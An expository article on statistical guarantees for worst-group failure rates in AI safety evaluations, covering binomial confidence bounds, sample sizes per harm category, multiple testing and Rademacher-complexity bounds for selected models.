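# Generalisation guarantees for worst-group risk in AI safety evaluations

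## What is worst-group risk, and what would certifying it mean?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something harmful when a user asks for it or gives it the opportunity. The testers collect prompts and sort them into categories of harm, such as self-harm, fraud or weapons. The model answers each prompt, and a judge (a person, a second language model or a small classifier) labels the response harmful or harmless. The testers then count the harmful responses in each category. AI companies publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, has separate evaluations for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and election integrity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a "safe completion rate" for each category, the share of responses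 that the company's safety policies allow. Most public tests work similarly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only metric.

Such a count covers only the prompts in the test. Anyone deciding whether to release, buy or regulate the model also cares about untested prompts, especially those in the category where the model does worst. Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how results on a sample carry over to new data. Whether it can turn a table of test results into a guarantee for the worst category depends a good deal on exactly what is guaranteed.

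Call each harm category a group, and number the groups from 1 to K. Each group g has its own distribution of prompts, P_g, which describes what prompts of that kind turn up and how often. The failure rate, or risk, of the group is then

R_g = the probability that the model's response to a random prompt from P_g is harmful,

and the worst-group risk is the largest of these numbers, max(R_1, …, R_K).

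R_g depends on the evaluation as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate belongs jointly to the model, the procedure that tries to provoke the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way the testers sample. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI built its category tests around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and ran them without the filters that surround the model in the product. P_g is therefore a distribution of hard cases here, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

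### Why the average misleads

Suppose one category makes up 0.5% of all prompts and the model fails on 20% of the prompts in that category. The category adds 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. A reader who sees only the overall rate rise from 0.3% to 0.4% cannot tell that the model now gives harmful answers to one in five prompts in that category.

Real categories can be even rarer. In the figures that Yu and colleagues take from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of prompts concern self-harm. A model that failed on all of them would lose about 0.05 percentage points from its average score. A benchmark average has a further weakness, because it weights each category by the number of prompts the designers happened to write for it.

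The same gap appeared in image recognition. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with each bird pasted onto a background of water or land. The combinations of bird and background make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. The network classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

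An average over real use is the right measure for someone who wants to know how many bad responses a service will produce next month. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying a model's rate of non-refusal in each category by how common the category is in real use, since risk depends on exposure as well as behaviour. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts. If such prompts make up 0.05% of queries, the calculation gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one query in 90,000. (A response that is not a refusal may still be harmless, so the figure is only a rough guide to harm.) But the result changes with the traffic. If a company puts the same model into a counselling app where 30% of prompts concern self-harm, the figure rises to 0.66% of queries, about 600 times as much.

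### One bound for every mix of traffic

A bound on the worst group removes the need to know the traffic. Let q_1, …, q_K be the shares of the groups in some stream of prompts, adding up to 1. The failure rate on that stream is the weighted average

q_1R_1 + q_2R_2 + … + q_KR_K.

A weighted average of the groups' failure rates cannot exceed the highest of them, and it equals the highest when all the weight is on the worst group. So the maximum failure rate over all possible mixtures of the groups equals the maximum over the groups themselves. Sagawa and colleagues derive this from the fact that a linear programme has an optimum at a corner of its feasible region. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) uses the same linearity for a model that learns from the data of many separate devices and will then serve an unknown mixture of their users. If every R_g is at most 1%,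 the overall failure rate is at most 1% in the general chatbot, the counselling app and anything in between.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the case where every user asks about the worst subject. Mohri and colleagues therefore also take the maximum over a restricted set of mixtures. Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts in one category and on 0.1% everywhere else, and the operator can be sure that the bad category never exceeds 2% of traffic. The highest overall failure rate is then 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%. That is a legitimate guarantee about the service as a whole, but prompts in the bad category still fail 20% of the time.

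The equivalence holds for any shares q_g, but it assumes that each P_g stays fixed, so it doesn't cover changes within a category. If people who used to ask about self-harm directly start framing the request as role-play, P_g changes and the old R_g no longer applies. The bound also doesn't cover prompts that belong to none of the named groups.

### What a certificate is

Testers never observe R_g. They observe n_g prompts from group g and the number of failures among them, and with other prompts they would have got another number. A certificate is a statement that a risk is at most ε, produced by a procedure that is wrong with probability at most δ. The usual way to obtain one is to compute an upper confidence bound U from the test data, with

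Pr(max over g of R_g ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ,

and to issue the certificate if U comes out at ε or lower. For worst-group risk the δ has to cover all K categories at once, which makes it harder to satisfy than K separate statements at the same level.

ε is the highest failure rate the certificate allows. With ε = 1%, a certified model could still give up to 10,000 harmful responses to a million prompts in a category. δ limits the chance that, through luck in the prompts drawn, the test certifies a model whose failure rate is above ε. Suppose the testers decide beforehand to certify a failure rate of at most 1% in a single category whenever a model answers 299 prompts without a failure. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% passes with probability 0.99^299, which is just under 5%, as Kaur also calculates, and a worse model passes less often. This procedure therefore has ε = 1% and δ = 5%.

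The multiplication 0.99 × 0.99 × … is valid only if the prompts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn independently from the same P_g. Neither 300 rewordings of ten requests nor 300 prompts picked because they looked interesting would meet this condition.

### Which chance events a claim averages over

Chance enters a test at several points. The testers might have drawn other prompts. The model might have given another response, since language models choose their words partly at random and can refuse a request once and comply the next time. And another judge, or the same judge on another run, might have labelled the response differently. R_g averages over prompts and over responses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two with the law of total variance:

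total variance = data variance + prediction variance,

where the data variance comes from the choice of questions and the prediction variance from the model's varying answers to one question.

Two hypothetical models show why the split matters. Model A always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the others, while model B fails 2% of the time on every prompt, so both have R_g = 2%. All of model A's variance is data variance, so drawing five responses to each prompt gives testers no more information than drawing one. For model B, each extra response gives as much information as a new prompt. Testers do not know beforehand which of the two they have, so only new prompts are sure to help.

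Wang notes that only the prediction variance matters to someone who cares only about a fixed list of questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the test and "generalised accuracy" for performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the comparison of language models in *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, the intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in general. A certificate that covers untested prompts has to be about generalised performance, so error bars from rerunning the same prompts are too narrow for it.

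Published results do not always make clear which rate they give. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported there that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate a user experiences. The two rates can differ widely. If a prompt counts as a failure when any of its five responses is harmful, model A above fails on 2% of prompts and model B on 9.6%.

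A judge's bias, however, does not average out as prompts accumulate. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five language models as judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark that scores the quality of conversations. The scenario was the largest source of variance in a single observation, but differences in strictness between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the overall benchmark score. Harm labels may vary less between judges than these quality scores did. Still, a bound based on one judge's labels is a bound on how often that judge would label a response harmful. Turning it into a bound on R_g requires some knowledge of the judge's errors.

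### A fixed model, a chosen model and a near-best model

Learning theory offers several similar-looking kinds of guarantee. In the simplest, the developer freezes the model, the testers then draw their prompts, and the bound U holds for that model with probability 1 − δ. The calculation does not depend on the model's size or training, because the test prompts influenced neither. Anthropic meets part of this condition by running its evaluations on the final snapshots of its models, unless it states otherwise.

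That reasoning no longer holds if the developer uses the test results to choose the model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on 299 prompts and ships one that has no failures. Each version has a 5% chance of passing every prompt. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes every prompt is about 64%. The bound therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once, so that it holds for whichever one the developer picks. Mohri and colleagues prove a bound of this kind that holds simultaneously for all models in a class and all mixtures of groups. It includes an additional term, the Rademacher complexity, which measures the class's capacity to fit noise.

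Training is the extreme case of using data to choose a model. In its worst group, the bird network of Sagawa and colleagues classified 100% of the training pictures correctly, but 60% of new ones. A developer who draws new prompts after choosing the model avoids this problem entirely, because the model is fixed before the prompts are drawn.

Many theorems about worst-group learning promise something else again, namely that the model a method produces is nearly as good as the best one in its class:

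worst-group risk of the chosen model ≤ lowest worst-group risk in the class + ε.

The difference between the two risks is the excess risk. A small excess risk is useful to people who design training methods, but it does not limit how much harm a model does. If the best model in the class fails on 15% of prompts in its worst category, a model within one percentage point of it may fail on 16%. A model can also satisfy a 1% limit while far better ones exist. A safety certificate needs the absolute bound, for the model or the combination of model and filters that people will use. The fixed-model version is enough if the test prompts were not used to produce or select the model. Otherwise the bound must hold for all the candidates.

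### What 95% confidence refers to

For a sound certificate, δ = 5% means that, over many repetitions, the procedure wrongly certifies a model in at most 5% of tests. It does not mean that a particular certified model has a 95% chance of being within the limit. Suppose 1,000 models take the 299-prompt test, of which 900 fail slightly more than 1% of the time and 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 pass by luck, and all 100 of the others pass. The 45 errors in 1,000 tests are within the 5% limit, but 45 of the 145 certificates, or 31%, are false. If all 1,000 models had been over the limit, every certificate would be false.

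Estimating the probability that a particular model is unsafe requires an estimate of that probability from before the test. Kaur multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio of the result's probability for an unsafe model to its probability for an acceptable one, which gives the odds after the test. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "acceptable" means 0.5%, the ratio for a clean result on 520 prompts is (0.99/0.995)^520, or about 0.07. Someone who started with even odds should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 7%, while someone who started with nine-to-one odds that it was unsafe should put it at about 40%.

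The certificate is attractive because it requires no prior estimate of the model's risk. Its error rate stays below δ whatever the true risk is, so a developer and a regulator who disagree about how risky the model is likely to be can still agree on the test. But the guarantee covers only the test's error rate, so each of them still has to judge what the result implies about the model.

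## How many test prompts does each harm category need?

Suppose testers draw n prompts independently from one harm category's distribution, collect one response to each from a frozen model, and accept the judge's labels. Each response then has the same probability of being labelled harmful, independently of the others, so the testers can calculate the sample size from the binomial distribution.

### A test with no failures

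Let p be the model's true failure rate. The model gets through one prompt without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The upper confidence bound U is the rate at which the probability of a clean result has dropped to δ:

(1 − U)^n = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

A model with a failure rate above U had less than a δ chance of producing the testers' clean result. Setting U equal to ε and solving for n gives the sample size for a given limit, n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε). With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 this is 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 prompts. Kaur gives the same threshold, and 29,956 prompts for a limit of 0.01%. The number of prompts grows in proportion to 1/ε.

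For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so the bound at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications. They advise using it for more than 30 patients. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, and the two get closer as n grows.

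### Counting the failures

If k of the n responses are harmful, the same reasoning applies to the probability of seeing k failures or fewer:

U = the largest p for which Pr(at most k failures in n prompts) ≥ δ.

The probability is the sum, over j from 0 to k, of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. This method produces the Clopper-Pearson interval, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934. U has no simple formula when k is above zero, but any statistics package computes it. Keeping U at 0.1% takes about 4,740 prompts with one failure, 6,290 with two and 7,750 with three.

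Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because for all but very small error rates it fails in almost exactly a fraction δ of tests. A different formula therefore could not give a much tighter bound from the same data. Langford adds that the method's only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently.

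Published intervals are often two-sided, which makes a difference here. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. Half of δ then goes to the lower end of the interval, the clean-result bound becomes 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), and a limit of 0.1% needs 3,688 trials. A certificate makes no claim about the lower end and can spend all of δ on the upper one. (The trials of Nazeri and colleagues are repeated responses to a single prompt, so their bound covers that prompt and not a category.)

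### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs 1.5 million prompts

Textbooks on learning theory usually start from a different bound, Hoeffding's inequality. It covers any score between 0 and 1, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true mean ≤ observed mean + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If a test produces no failures, the observed mean is zero, so the square-root term must be 0.001 or less. That requires n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.001²), or about 1.5 million prompts, 500 times as many as the exact calculation requires.

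Both bounds are correct, but Hoeffding's is looser because of a step that Langford makes explicit when deriving it from the binomial bound. A model with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), of producing no failures in n prompts. Hoeffding's form replaces this probability with a larger number, e^(−2np²). For p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, the actual probability is 5%, but Hoeffding's form gives 99.4%. Because its exponent contains p² instead of p, the number of prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε² with Hoeffding's form and 1/ε with the exact method.

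Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance. It has to hold even for a fair coin, whose variance is 1/4, so it is loose for a response that fails one time in a thousand, whose variance is about 0.001. The inequality is only modestly looser than the exact method when the failure rate is far from zero. In Langford's example, a classifier that makes 38 errors in 100 has a 90% interval of 26% to 50% with Hoeffding's inequality and 30% to 47% with the exact method.

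Bernstein-type bounds put the variance back. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a version that uses only V, the variance observed in the sample:

true mean ≤ observed mean + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

If no response fails, V is zero, so the square-root term disappears and the remaining term shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Meeting the 0.1% limit then takes 8,609 prompts.

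| Bound | Value after a clean result | Prompts for a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact binomial | 1 − δ^(1/n) | 2,995 |
| Variance-sensitive binomial approximation (Langford) | 2 ln(1/δ) / n | 5,992 |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) | 8,609 |
| Hoeffding | √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) | about 1.5 million |

The exact bound is the right choice for yes-or-no labels. The empirical Bernstein bound is useful when the judge grades each response on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful), because the binomial distribution does not describe such scores.

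Error bars in reports on language models usually rest on the central limit theorem rather than on either of these methods, according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The theorem is used to treat the observed rate as normally distributed, with an estimated standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate. When r is zero, the error bar has no width, even if the test used only 20 prompts. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

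Bowyer and colleagues find Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice and prefer the approximate Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. That is sensible for error bars on a chart, which only need to be accurate on average, but a certificate must keep the error rate at or below δ whatever the true failure rate is. With a one-sided Wilson bound, 2,703 clean prompts would be enough to certify the 0.1% limit, but a model exactly at the limit would pass that test 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% allowed.

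The Bayesian answer depends on the prior. A uniform prior on the failure rate gives 2,994 prompts, almost the same as the exact bound. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, gives about 1,920. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results when no event has occurred, and recommends using real prior information.

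### The smallest category sets the bound

The testers compute an upper bound U_g for each of the K categories, and the largest U_g is the bound on worst-group risk. If no category has any failures, the largest U_g comes from the category with the fewest prompts.

Suppose a model never fails on a test with 12 categories, eleven with 10,000 prompts each and one with 50. Pooling all 110,050 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate for that mixture. The bound on worst-group risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, and adding a million prompts to the large categories would not lower it. If the testers had spread the same 110,050 prompts evenly across the categories, the bound would have been 0.033%.

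The 5.8% is the highest failure rate that 50 prompts cannot rule out, not an estimate of how often the model fails in that category. People who monitor drug safety face the same problem when they apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients by age or sex. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out the paradox that the rule may give a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than the side effect really has.

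Small categories are common in AI testing. Bowyer and colleagues note that LiveBench, a regularly updated test of general ability, averages 55 examples per task. They also note that some of the 23 categories in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath contain fewer than three problems. If a safety category had only two prompts and neither produced a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 78%.

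### When the number of categories matters

*AILuminate* (2025), the safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories. Testers do not need a stricter δ in each category to bound the risk of the worst group, even though 12 categories give 12 chances for a lucky result.

Let h be the category with the highest true failure rate. Nobody knows which one it is, but the frozen model and the prompt distributions determine it before the testers draw anything. The bound for that category, U_h, is too low with probability at most δ. Whenever U_h is high enough,

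max over g of U_g ≥ U_h ≥ R_h = max over g of R_g,

so the largest of the bounds lies above the worst-group risk. Luck in the other categories can only push the maximum up. The argument holds for any K and allows any dependence between the categories' results.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, developed it for products that must meet several standards at once, such as upholstery fabric, which has separate requirements for strength, colourfastness, flammability and more. Berger tests each property at level δ, accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, and proves that the chance of accepting a fabric that falls below any standard is at most δ. A second theorem shows that under mild conditions the highest possible chance is exactly δ, so the individual tests cannot be made looser. The hardest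 case is a product with one property just below standard and all the others excellent. In the 12-category test, a model that fails 0.1% of the time in one category and never in the rest has a 5% chance of passing. If it failed at that rate in all 12, its chance of passing would be 0.05^12, or practically zero.

The number of categories matters when the testers make a separate claim about each one. Suppose they test 2,995 prompts per category and declare that every category without a failure has a failure rate below 0.1%, whether or not the others passed. If all 12 true rates are exactly 0.1% and the results are independent, the chance that they wrongly declare at least one category to be below 0.1% is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. The number of categories also matters for a published table of 12 upper bounds if readers are to trust all of them together.

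The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this distinction too. Its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) considers a trial where success on any one of ten independent measures would count as proof that a drug works. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of a false favourable result, the chance of at least one is about 22%. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in its summary of the guidance that no adjustment for multiple testing is necessary when a drug has to succeed on both of two measures.

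The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by K. The probability that at least one of 12 bounds fails is no greater than the sum of their 12 probabilities of failure, so bounds at level 0.05/12 all hold together with probability at least 95%. The number of prompts per category becomes

n = ln(0.05/12) / ln(0.999), or 5,478.

That is 1.8 times the uncorrected number. The number of prompts needed per category grows only with the logarithm of K, so adding categories raises it slowly. With 100 categories, each would need 7,598 prompts. The total still grows faster than K, because each new category needs its own prompts and slightly raises the number that every other category needs.

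The worst-group certificate is a single statement that all 12 rates are below 0.1%. If the testers make it only when every category passes, it needs no correction for multiple testing. They should decide beforehand whether to publish only that statement or the individual results as well.

### How often a good model fails the test

The calculations so far limit the chance of accepting a bad model, known in acceptance sampling as the consumer's risk. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a model that meets the standard. Requiring zero failures in every category makes the producer's risk very high.

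A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 in every category has a failure rate a tenth of the 0.1% limit. It has a 74% chance of answering 2,995 prompts in one category without a failure. To pass in all 12 categories, it must answer 35,940 prompts without a failure, and the chance of that is 0.9999^35,940, or about 3%. Nearly every such model would be refused a certificate, and on average it would have failures in about three of the 12 categories.

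Testers can reduce the producer's risk by allowing a few failures per category and drawing enough prompts to keep the upper bound at 0.1%. Protection against bad models is the same in every row of the table.

| Failures allowed per category | Prompts per category | Prompts in all 12 categories | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | about 36,000 | 3% |
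| 1 | about 4,740 | about 57,000 | 36% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 76,000 | 73% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | about 93,000 | 91% |

For this model, making the test 2.6 times as large raises the chance of passing from near zero to 91%. The figure of 2,995 is best read as the minimum size for a test that almost no imperfect model will pass.

Even the largest test in the table often rejects acceptable models whose failure rates are closer to the limit. A model that fails 0.05% of the time in every category has half the allowed failure rate, but it passes less than one time in 10,000. Giving it a 90% chance of passing would take roughly 46,000 prompts per category, with 35 failures allowed in each. The number of prompts depends on ε and also on the gap between the model's failure rate and ε, which here is the gap between 0.05% and 0.1%.

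The number of prompts needed grows without bound as the gap closes. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for the probability that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure not seen before. Even if that probability is below the limit from the start, any valid rule for when to stop testing can take arbitrarily long on average if the probability is close enough to the limit. Once the probability is clearly below the limit, their procedure stops after a further delay that grows only with the logarithm of the testing time so far.

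Testers have to choose a row of the table before they see any results. Suppose they plan for no failures in 2,995 prompts, see one failure, and extend the test to 4,742 prompts to try to qualify under the second row. A model exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Procedures like that of Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using a bound that holds at every point in the test simultaneously, so testers may stop whenever they like.

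### Why no passive test can do better

A passive test draws prompts from P_g without selecting among them and bases its decision on the responses. No analysis of those responses can make the test work with far fewer than 1/ε prompts, for the following reason.

Let a be the probability that the test certifies a perfect model, one that never responds harmfully. Suppose a flawed model behaves the same way, except that each response in category g turns harmful with probability p, slightly above ε, independently of everything else. A valid test certifies the flawed model with probability at most δ.

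With probability (1 − p)^n, none of the flawed model's n responses in category g is harmful. In that event the testers see exactly what the perfect model would have shown them, and the test certifies the flawed model with probability a. Its overall chance of a certificate is therefore at least a(1 − p)^n. This has to be no greater than δ for every p above ε, however close, so

a(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(a/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

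For small ε the right-hand side is about ln(a/δ)/ε. If the test always certifies a perfect model, a equals 1 and the minimum for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 is 2,995, the same number that the clean-result test uses. Reducing the chance of certifying a perfect model to 90% lowers the minimum only to 2,889. The bound allows a test with no prompts only if a is no larger than δ. For example, a test that ignores the responses and certifies 5% of models at random satisfies the error limit with no prompts, but it is useless.

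The testers cannot reduce the number of prompts needed by reading the prompts and responses closely, because nothing in a harmless response shows which of the two models produced it. Sampling many responses to each prompt does not help either if the failures are concentrated in a fixed 0.1% of prompts. The flawed model differs from the perfect one in a single category, which could be any of the 12, so each category needs its own 2,995 prompts unless the testers know something that links the failure rates across categories.

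Kaur uses the same scaling to estimate when testing becomes impractical. Suppose testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and want to know whether a category's failure rate is p or half of p. If p is below about 0.0014%, the odds in favour of the higher rate will fall by less than half even if none of the prompts causes a failure. For such categories, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. The proof above doesn't rule this out, because it covers only testers who take prompts from P_g at their natural frequency and look only at the responses. For example, it doesn't apply to testers who deliberately oversample the prompts most likely to cause failures and correct for it afterwards.

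## When does a guarantee need Rademacher complexity, and what does it cost?

The figure of 2,995 prompts applies only if the system is fixed before testing. But developers often use test results to choose between system prompts (the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's message), harm filters or training runs. The bound must then allow for that choice, and how much it widens depends on the options the developer could have chosen.

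### Choosing from a list

Suppose a developer tests 100 configurations of a model on the same prompts and wants to be free to ship any of them that has no failures. A configuration whose failure rate in its worst category is above ε passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, where n is the number of prompts per category. The chance that at least one such configuration passes is at most 100 times as high. Setting 100(1 − ε)^n equal to δ gives

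n = ln(δ/100) / ln(1 − ε),

or 7,598 prompts per category for a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence. The certificate then covers every configuration that passes, so the developer can choose among them by some other measure, such as helpfulness, even one computed from the same data. The number of categories makes no difference, because each configuration still has to pass in all of them.

A list of M configurations needs about ln(M)/ε more prompts per category than a single configuration. Doubling the list adds about 700 prompts, and a million configurations would need only 16,803.

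In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of correction to system prompts. Their method computes an upper bound on the risk of each candidate prompt and returns the prompts whose bound is below a chosen limit. In one experiment, they tried 20 system prompts on 3,500 user messages, with an older 11-billion-parameter model and an automatic toxicity scorer. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of responses score no higher than 0.05 for toxicity, and chose the most helpful prompt that qualified. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score broke the limit. With that prompt, the model suggested a bomb when asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, but it refused with the prompt that the method selected.

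This certificate leaves up to 7.5% of responses unconstrained, which is far too many for a rare harm. The choice of risk measure causes this weakness more than the amount of data does. If one of the 20 prompts had produced no response above the toxicity limit in 3,500 messages, the argument above would have bounded the share of over-limit responses at 0.17%. The method can also return no prompt, in which case Zollo and colleagues suggest improving the model before deployment.

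Some choices require no extra test prompts. Suppose a filter blocks every response whose harm score is above a threshold, and the developer picks the threshold from 100 values. Lowering the threshold blocks more responses, so it can remove failures but never add any. Call a threshold "bad" if it leaves the worst category's true failure rate above 0.1%. If any bad threshold passes the test without a failure, the lowest bad threshold passes too. The chance that any bad threshold passes is therefore the chance that the lowest one does, which is at most 5% with 2,995 test prompts per category. Choosing among 100 unrelated system prompts would take 7,598 test prompts per category for the same guarantee, so the number of options is a poor measure of how much freedom the developer had.

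### What Rademacher complexity measures

Counting the candidates gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many, as there are when a developer trains a filter with adjustable weights on the test data. A guarantee then has to depend on how differently the candidates behave on the prompts in the sample.

Let ℓ_h(z) be 1 if system h responds harmfully to prompt z, and 0 if it does not. Toss a fair coin for each of the n prompts to give it a sign σ_i, either +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of the class of candidates is

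Rad_n = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ_h(z_i) ],

where E is the average over samples and coin tosses. The quantity in brackets is large if some candidate happens to fail on the prompts marked plus and not on those marked minus. The signs are pure noise, so a good match shows only that the class is flexible. If the class contains a candidate for every possible pattern of failures, the best match fails on exactly the plus prompts, about half of the total. The complexity is then 1/2, the highest value it can take. (If an adversary may also alter each prompt, the complexity of the resulting losses can be higher than that of the original ones.)

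For one system fixed before the test, there is nothing to maximise over. Each sign averages zero, so

Rad_n = (1/n) Σ E[σ_i] E[ℓ_h(z_i)] = 0.

A class that contains only the finished model has zero Rademacher complexity, whether that model is a simple rule or has a trillion parameters, because the other models that training could have produced are not in the class. A list of 100 system prompts that all fail on the same user prompts also has zero complexity.

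The standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all candidates at once:

R(h) ≤ observed failure rate of h + 2Rad_n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For a frozen model, the complexity term Rad_n is zero, so the Rademacher bound becomes Hoeffding's inequality. At a limit of 0.1%, it still needs 500 times as many prompts as the exact binomial bound.

### Why the gap is at most twice the complexity

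The proof starts from the largest generalisation gap in the class,

G = max over h of (R(h) − observed failure rate of h).

Replacing one of the n prompts changes each observed rate, and therefore G, by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with this property. It implies that G exceeds its average, E[G], by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. The remaining step is to bound E[G].

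Imagine a second sample of n prompts, z′_1, …, z′_n, which nobody has to draw in practice. R(h) is the average failure rate of h over all such samples, so E[G] is no larger than the average of

max over h of (1/n) Σ (ℓ_h(z′_i) − ℓ_h(z_i)).

Because z_i and z′_i come from the same distribution, swapping them reverses the sign of the i-th term without changing the average. Multiplying each term by a random sign σ_i therefore leaves the average unchanged too. Splitting the sum then gives one maximum for each sample, each with an average of Rad_n, so E[G] is at most 2Rad_n. This step, called symmetrisation, replaces the unknown true failure rates with something that depends only on how the candidates behave on samples.

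### The theorem for several groups

Mohri and colleagues extend the bound to K groups mixed in unknown shares. Let N be the total number of prompts and q = (q_1, …, q_K) the shares of the groups in future traffic. Their weighted Rademacher complexity is

Rad(q) = E[ max over h of Σ_g (q_g/n_g) Σ_i σ_{g,i} ℓ_h(z_{g,i}) ],

which gives each prompt the weight q_g/n_g. They also define the skewness of a mixture,

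s(q) = 1 + Σ_g (q_g − n_g/N)² / (n_g/N),

which measures how far the future traffic departs from the composition of the sample.

Let Q be the set of mixtures that the guarantee should cover, and suppose the losses lie between 0 and B. Q may contain infinitely many mixtures, so the proof uses a finite set Q_η with the property that every mixture in Q is within η of one in Q_η, adding up the absolute differences between the shares. Their Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all h and all q in Q,

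R_q(h) ≤ observed risk of h under q + 2Rad(q) + Bη + B√( s(q) ln(|Q_η|/δ) / (2N) ),

where R_q(h) is the risk on traffic with shares q and |Q_η| is the number of mixtures in Q_η. (One line of the printed proof omits the factor of 2 that the theorem includes.)

Expanding the square in the definition of skewness gives

s(q)/N = q_1²/n_1 + … + q_K²/n_K.

If the traffic has the same composition as the sample, this equals 1/N, and all N prompts count fully. If all the traffic goes to one group, it equals 1/n_g. Over all possible mixtures the maximum is 1/n_min, so only the smallest group's size matters. (The paper prints 1/n_min as the maximum skewness itself, which leaves out a factor of N.)

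In the earlier example with eleven categories of 10,000 prompts and one of 50, the maximum skewness is 110,050/50, or 2,201. This makes the last term in the theorem as large as if the whole test had 50 prompts. If the operator can be sure that the small category never exceeds 2% of traffic, s(q)/N is at most 0.02²/50 + 0.98²/10,000, and the term shrinks to its value for a test of about 9,600 prompts. This improvement applies only to the service's overall failure rate.

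For worst-group risk, Q needs to contain only the K mixtures that put all the traffic in one group. Then η can be zero, and for failure rates the theorem becomes

R_g(h) ≤ observed failure rate of h in group g + 2Rad_{n_g} + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n_g))

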